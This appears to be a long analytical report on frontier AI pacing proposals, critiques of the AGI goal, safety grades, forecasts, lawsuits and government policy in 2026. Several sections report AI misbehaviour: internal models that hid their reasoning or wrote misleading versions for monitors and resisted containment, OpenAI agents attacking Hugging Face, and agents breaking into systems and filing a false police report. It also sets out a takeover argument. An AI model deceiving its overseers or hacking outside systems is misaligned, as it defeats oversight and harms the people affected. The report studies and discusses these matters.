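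Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns about such a limit: that companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the delay finding better ways to train.

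The second concern is what researchers call an overhang, progress that a company has made but not yet used. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that someone could steal this progress, or that the company could use it all at once when the limit ended. They also think companies could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

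Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives more time and the companies could improve the standard later. They would like the limit much more if it also restricted research into better training methods. That seems right, since a perplexity limit is useful alongside other limits but too easy to get around by itself.

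Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring what happens inside a company more directly, by tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are closer to the danger that the July signatories described, but they would be harder to turn into a limit because companies could disagree about how much of a discovery to credit to the AI. An agreement would probably need both these figures and OpenAI's measure, which is more precise but less relevant.

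### Doubts among the staff

Even with a limit on training, companies would still have to decide what to do with the powerful models they already have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

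Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another suggestion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It cited the delay in pretraining as an example.

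The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean dozens of people or thousands. But neither company denied the report in the replies that Axios printed, and the sources' account of hidden reasoning matches what Pachocki had written under his own name in September. Anthropic is also right about internal use. Holding back releases may protect people from misuse, but a company could still use its best models to build better ones. The race may then speed up, and the public would know less about the resulting models.

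### What would make a promise to slow down credible

A company that promises to slow down has to convince rivals who would benefit from doubting it, so those rivals need a way to check that it is keeping its promise. With a shared measure, they would know what to check, but someone would still have to inspect the company.

Anthropic has gone some way towards this with its embedded evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, which they could share freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

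That reason is hard to dismiss. It recalls the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams take more risks when they know about each other's progress, but that finding applies to teams that cannot make binding agreements. Under an agreement, inspectors could see everything and tell rivals only whether the company had kept to the limit. This would work only if every party, including any Chinese companies that took part, trusted the inspectors.

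A team must also expect to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. If both teams in the two-team example have agreed on complete safety, a team that cheats does best by secretly lowering its safety level to about 0.82. It then wins two thirds of the time, and its expected value rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of about 0.09, less than a tenth of the value of winning safely, would remove the temptation.

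In the real race, a penalty of a tenth of the prize could still be larger than any court would impose. An ordinary fine would hardly deter companies that expect AGI to transform the world economy, and it might be impossible to collect from a company that already controlled a superintelligence. The penalty would therefore have to come early and affect the race itself, for example by cutting off a company's supply of chips or stopping its training runs. Only governments could reliably do this, and so far no such penalty backs any of the companies' shared limits.

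An agreement among American companies alone could still allow a short pause. Chinese models are only months behind, so the American companies would probably keep their lead through a joint pause of a few weeks, but they would very likely lose it during a pause of a year unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

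## How researchers, outside assessors and the public judge the goal

The companies' pacing proposals mostly assume that somebody will build AGI. Many people outside the companies question the goal itself, for at least four reasons. Some consider AGI too vague to be a goal, and others think the wish to build it comes from a harmful ideology. A third group thinks AGI is the wrong way to picture how AI will change the world, and a fourth thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. These critics disagree with one another as much as with the companies, since someone who thinks AGI is a meaningless idea can hardly fear that it will end humanity.

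### A goal that nobody can define

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that a contested goal makes it harder for researchers to choose good ones. They describe six traps:

- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- A vague goal encourages bad science, because no result counts as a failure.
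- Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones.
- Money, luck or fashion selects the goal. One example is the definition in OpenAI's charter, which makes economic value the measure of success.
- Developers put off deciding what a system is for, because it should be able to do everything.
- The field leaves out disciplines and communities that should help to set its goals.

They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one.

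One reply is that people can define AGI more carefully. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves credit the "Levels of AGI" paper with making the disagreements explicit. Another reply is that a goal can be useful without a sharp definition, just as medicine makes progress even though doctors disagree about what health is.

Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Greg Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI and left reporters to choose the definition, which is very close to the first trap. But the general model he was describing also helped improve a result about prime numbers that specialists had worked on for years. Work on making models more general has produced real science, though nobody agrees where it should end. The objection is therefore much stronger against announcements that AGI has arrived than against the research.

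### Ideology and present harms

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political case in the journal First Monday in 2024. They group seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, these movements rank minds by intelligence and hope to replace present humanity with something better. People with ties to the movements helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru and Torres argue that the prospect of AGI bringing utopia or extinction makes badly paid data work, biased systems and the copying of artwork look like minor problems.

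Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product for a defined use, and nobody can do that for a system meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres would rather developers build well-defined systems for particular tasks.

The historical argument is the weaker half of the case, because an idea with unpleasant origins can still be right. The goal has also spread well beyond these movements. Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Mark Zuckerberg both say they are building superintelligence, and commercial reasons explain their plans at least as well as longtermism does.

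The claim about distraction is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people worry less about its immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential risk throughout. The experiments measured public concern, not how legislators spend their time or companies spend their money.

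By late 2026, present harms were harder to separate from future ones. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people who worry about loss of control and people who worry about corporate negligence could both cite the attack. The engineering argument also looks stronger than it did in 2024, because OpenAI had not foreseen what its agents would do even in its own test environment.

### AI as a normal technology

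Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the third objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term does not imply that AI is trivial. But if AI's effects depend on how fast institutions change, no single level of ability will suddenly transform the world, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI will have little significance.

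Progress in medicine fits their account. AlphaFold 2 solved much of the protein structure problem in 2020, but six years later Isomorphic Labs was still preparing to apply for its first human trial.

The main reply is that an AI company can use its own models as soon as they work, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. If those models speed up AI research, the next models arrive sooner. OpenAI's researchers were already relying heavily on agents by the summer of 2026. A dangerous system can also do harm without wide adoption, since one group of agents was enough to attack Hugging Face.

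Forecasters are divided on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry professionals and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century" by 2040, about as important as electricity. They gave another 35% to two higher levels, comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore still respectable as a claim about the economy, though much less convincing about what happens inside the companies.

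### Too dangerous to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers grow a model by adjusting an enormous number of parameters, and nobody can read its goals from them.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so the model may acquire goals that produce good behaviour in training and something else later. Evolution, for example, rewarded people for having children, and people invented contraception.
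3. A superintelligence with goals of its own would want resources and would not want people to interfere, and it would be able to get its way.
4. People would have no second chance, so they would have to solve the problem before they could test the solution.

They want an international treaty that halts this kind of development and puts large collections of AI chips under supervision. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a more limited measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

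In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution because evolution was not directed at producing creatures that behave well in new surroundings, while developers can test a model in many situations, look inside it and retrain it. Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on lessons from weaker models carrying over to stronger ones. The ban proposed in the Statement could prevent anyone from building systems close to superintelligence, which scientists may need to study before they can agree that a superintelligence is safe.

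The first two steps of the argument look stronger after 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. By November, employees were telling Axios that some internal models had hidden their reasoning. None of this proves the fourth step. OpenAI could stop, tighten its controls and continue, so people did get a second chance with these systems. The main disagreement is over how long that will remain true, and evidence from weaker systems cannot settle it.

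The objection has also gained ground among the people it is aimed at, since OpenAI's leaders now accept in principle that superintelligence needs limits.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses the companies. It covers nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from the harm their products already do to their plans for controlling far more capable systems. Staff collect evidence from public documents and an optional company survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

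The table shows the July 2026 edition, with the overall grades from December 2025 for comparison. The existential safety area covers plans to keep superintelligence under control.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
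| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (as Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | D | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

Small changes in the letter grades mean little because some scores fall just below a cutoff. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The low grades for existential safety are a more reliable finding because they apply across the industry and have barely changed. In the December edition, no company got above a D in that area and five got an F, The Independent reported.

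The reviewers called the companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". They doubted that interpretability research and reading a model's chain of thought would be enough, because noticing a problem does not prevent it. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to restore its commitment and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. It found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and it described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

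Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Five companies had taken part in the previous edition, all for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees their participation as a sign that they care about the result.

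Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight developers. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, so they can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can study the models freely. This is a fair point about safeguards that only work on a company's own servers, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. An open-weight developer could write one as easily as any other company, and Meta, which also releases open models, has one.

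There are other reasons to treat the grades with caution. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and Axios points out that several of the reviewers have strong views about the danger. A company that publishes more gives the reviewers more to credit, even if its models are no safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades reflect neither the Hugging Face attack nor the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause parts of their work, all of which came later.

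### What the public and AI researchers want

Pollsters have asked the public whether anyone should build superintelligence, mostly on behalf of groups that want limits on it. The Future of Life Institute commissioned an American poll, the campaign group ControlAI commissioned a British one from YouGov, and the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, ran its own survey in the United States.

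| Poll | Sample and date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September and October 2025 | How people should develop superhuman AI, if at all | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% wanted fast development |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
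| Sentience Institute | US adults, 2023 | A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63% in favour |

The results are surprisingly similar for three different questions in two countries. But the 2025 American poll combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI, and it is hard to disagree with waiting until something is safe. In none of the three questions did pollsters ask what people would give up for a ban, or whether they would still want one if China did not join. The polls are good evidence that the "strong public buy-in" in the Statement does not exist, but weaker evidence that voters would support a particular treaty or accept its drawbacks.

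Newer figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 concern AI's effects rather than whether to build it. In that survey, 42% of the public and 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About two thirds of each group expected AI to make personal relationships worse.

AI researchers have been more willing than the public to continue developing AI. In late 2023, when the best models were far weaker than they are now, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

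The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in March 2025. About 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until people could fully control the resulting systems. But 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than to pursue AGI directly, and 82% wanted any AGI built by a private company to be publicly owned. Public ownership seems inconsistent with the plans of every company that has announced AGI as a goal.

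The survey's best-known figure is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the advances of 2026, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as what the field thinks today. Those advances do not strictly refute the respondents' view, because developers also changed their methods, especially by adding much more reinforcement learning. But anyone who took the figure as a reason to expect slow progress was wrong.

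### How the companies' forecasts compare with outside ones

Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Dario Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In its forecasts, AGI means a commercial system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, with running costs no more than five times the cost of a human worker.

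The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expect it in 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Including that chance lowers the experts' 50% estimate for 2050 to roughly 40%, and the overall chance passes 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

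The panel's definition explains part of the gap. Under it, a single occupation that AI could not yet do would be enough to delay AGI. The forecast also depends on when panellists agree that AGI has arrived, which could be later than its actual arrival. But Hassabis and Amodei also set very high standards, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap of some 20 years.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it was too cautious. It also predicted METR's time horizon, which here means the time a human expert would need for a software task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

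Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model's time horizon would grow from just over three hours to eight in less than ten months, by early 2027.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd, although people had accused him of believing the companies' hype. The heads of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18.

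AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of predictions, is at most weak evidence against Todd. By August it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including three from company leaders: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts are a tiny sample, and the tracker selects prominent ones. It also marks a forecast as missed if it comes true a year late, which is the pattern Todd describes. Amodei made his prediction in March 2025 and gave it three to six months. Under Todd's rule it would have had until about September 2026.

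If the same correction held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years could stretch to nine, which would put AGI no later than 2035, still well before the panel's dates. But the correction is based on short forecasts, and it could fail badly if the remaining problems, such as learning on the job or having original ideas, differ in kind from those developers have solved.

Other forecasters' AGI dates have been moving closer to the companies' dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, a LessWrong post, finds that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates later in 2025, but that everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters, who predict when AI will automate coding, also moved their dates slightly earlier. These forecasters read much the same evidence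 and one another's work, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it independently.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a Californian court in San Francisco. They asked the court to do what the Statement on Superintelligence had asked of governments. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want two orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The other would bar them from letting AI systems run or direct research into more capable ones.

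The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
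- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

If a court accepted the second item, the goal that these companies have announced would itself be illegal in California.

A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. That explains why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, a claim reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits have a reasonable chance of meeting this first requirement.

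They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as public health. The best precedent is probably a 2017 case in which a California appeals court held lead paint manufacturers responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also focuses mainly on AI companies' knowledge of the danger. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk's talk of "civilization destruction" and a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists press-reported incidents in which AI agents got into an Australian government health database,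 tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The incidents would support a legal case better than the quotations. A court can decide whether an agent broke into a computer and what the developer should have done to prevent it. Proving that a future system will cause a catastrophe is much harder, and an executive who gives odds of disaster has not admitted to breaking a law. California courts have also sometimes refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law where a remedy would require them to make complicated economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI would be an extreme example of such a remedy.

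The first order would also be awkward to apply. The judge would need a way to tell whether one model is more capable than another, and the companies have not agreed on one. Read literally, the order would let the companies release any model they had built by 12 November, including internal ones that many employees reportedly thought too dangerous to release. Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese developers are not defendants and could carry on as before. The nonprofits reject that last point as an excuse, saying that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable.

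Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on a separate suit with the opposite complaint, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

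## How governments treat companies that aim at AGI

The nonprofits asked a court to order a halt because no legislature had done so. No government has banned attempts to build AGI, and none requires companies to ask permission first. Governments differ in whether they treat building AGI as something to pursue, a danger or a company's private business, and in what they can force a developer to do.

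| Government | Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | How it treats the goal | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Super Intelligence" has been the official term for all AI since September 2026 | A prize, which companies may pursue as they like until a model seems to threaten security | Withdrawal of a model through export controls; documents and testimony in investigations |
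| European Union | Not in the rules of its AI Act | A company's own business, provided it manages the risks of its largest models | Risk assessments, incident reports, access for evaluators, withdrawal from the market, fines |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister warns of AI that improves itself | A danger that countries should control together | Little that is specific to frontier models |
| China | Leaders mention "general AI", but the main national targets concern adoption | Part of a strategic industry | Tests of public chatbots; export licences, under a draft |

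### The American prize

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commission defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, a stricter definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. The government would have AI, cloud and data-centre companies build the system under long contracts, and would give their supplies the priority it normally keeps for the most urgent defence programmes.

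The commission gave little evidence that China had such a programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open race could also provoke an attack. They expected rival states to sabotage a country's AI projects rather than let it gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Wang now runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

President Trump's Genesis Mission is meant to give scientists an AI platform that uses government data and computers. In November 2025 he compared it to the Manhattan Project. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims at American dominance in AI through less regulation, more data centres and more exports. The plan does not mention AGI, but it calls for research on controlling AI systems and for federal tests of frontier models.

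Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before they release the model to other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

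The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. The service also sees a shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, towards security against cyberattacks and similar threats. This shift matters for AGI because a model that could do most office work, or automate AI research, would escape the review if it were poor at hacking. The order also does nothing to slow training or internal use.

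### Licensing in practice

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, applying export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service cannot easily check every customer's nationality.

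| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's export controls force Anthropic to withdraw both models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores its models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
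| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework but does not publish it |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a government review |

A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts, backed by a penalty for acting without it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the administration assembled the equivalent in stages:

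1. Officials decide which models concern them, by standards that the public cannot see.
2. The action against Anthropic showed every developer what could happen to a model that worried them.
3. Two weeks later OpenAI gave up the open launch it had planned for GPT-5.6. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI also told the government which partners would get the model.
4. OpenAI launched the model widely only after the administration had agreed.
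5. Other developers now have good reason to ask first, even though the order does not require it.

Others besides Trump's critics hold this view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In October the legal publication Lawfare also called the result a de facto licensing system.

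The main objection is that the June order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, adds that a president could not create one without authority from an existing or new law, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. But the government did not need the order to act against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's export controls rest on a 2018 law, and Congress exempted most decisions under that law from the usual court review. The order's disclaimer does not limit that power.

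"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes June and July, although the description rests on the treatment of only two companies. In some ways the arrangement is worse for developers than a formal licence, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

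Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refusing the other. It also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, though it accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. That would be better than the present arrangement, because a government that can block a dangerous model also needs a known procedure for allowing its release.

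GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent test of the completed framework. OpenAI had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. According to Constantin, Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had requested no changes. The first customers were businesses in a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in both their version and the one planned for ChatGPT subscribers. Those safeguards may have satisfied the reviewers, or the review may have been light. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the administration has published neither its findings nor the framework.

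### "Super Intelligence" as official policy

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. Agencies are to use the new term, or "SI", in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Officials may now use the same term for a spam filter and for a system that is more intelligent than all of humanity, so Congress would have to define the latter separately if it wanted to regulate it.

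That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord relies on the companies to police themselves, with some checks by outsiders, and leaves room for later laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which is not something a court can enforce. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

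The policy relied on companies to police themselves, but that day, while Altman was giving a speech to developers, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* reports that it will coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups. A body led by the head of the intelligence agencies could become a serious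 regulator, but the force's stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that month that the administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". Altman had just told his staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors that AI runs on. A government would be unlikely to treat such a plan as a company's private business. So far, though, the accord gives officials no new power to enter a laboratory, stop a training run or impose a fine.

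### Investigators and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can force companies to answer questions. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

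The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It has no authority over the goal of building AGI, but it can investigate whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. That could give published safety frameworks more force than the companies intended, since a company that promises a test and skips it may have deceived the people who relied on the promise. Such cases usually end in an order that the FTC can supervise for years. They come after the fact, so they suit repeated small failures much better than a single catastrophe.

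States have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and the complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has further obligations under the promises it made to two attorneys general during its restructuring.

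### The European Union regulates models, whatever their makers intend

The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this group if the model is capable enough.

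The presumption applies regardless of whether a company wants to build AGI. DeepSeek, which has made AGI its purpose, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb multiplies those two numbers by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption does not cover V3. It does cover Mistral Large 2, which the research group Epoch AI estimated took roughly twice the threshold to train, although Mistral's head does not believe in AGI.

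It is mostly sensible to regulate companies by the models they train rather than by their ambitions, because training runs are easier to measure and a mission statement does not make a weak model dangerous. But a company's plans can reveal risks that its present models do not. Lawmakers were aware of some of these risks, and in the preamble they mention models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as problems of human control.

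A developer whose model crosses the threshold must do the following:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so
- test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other security failures

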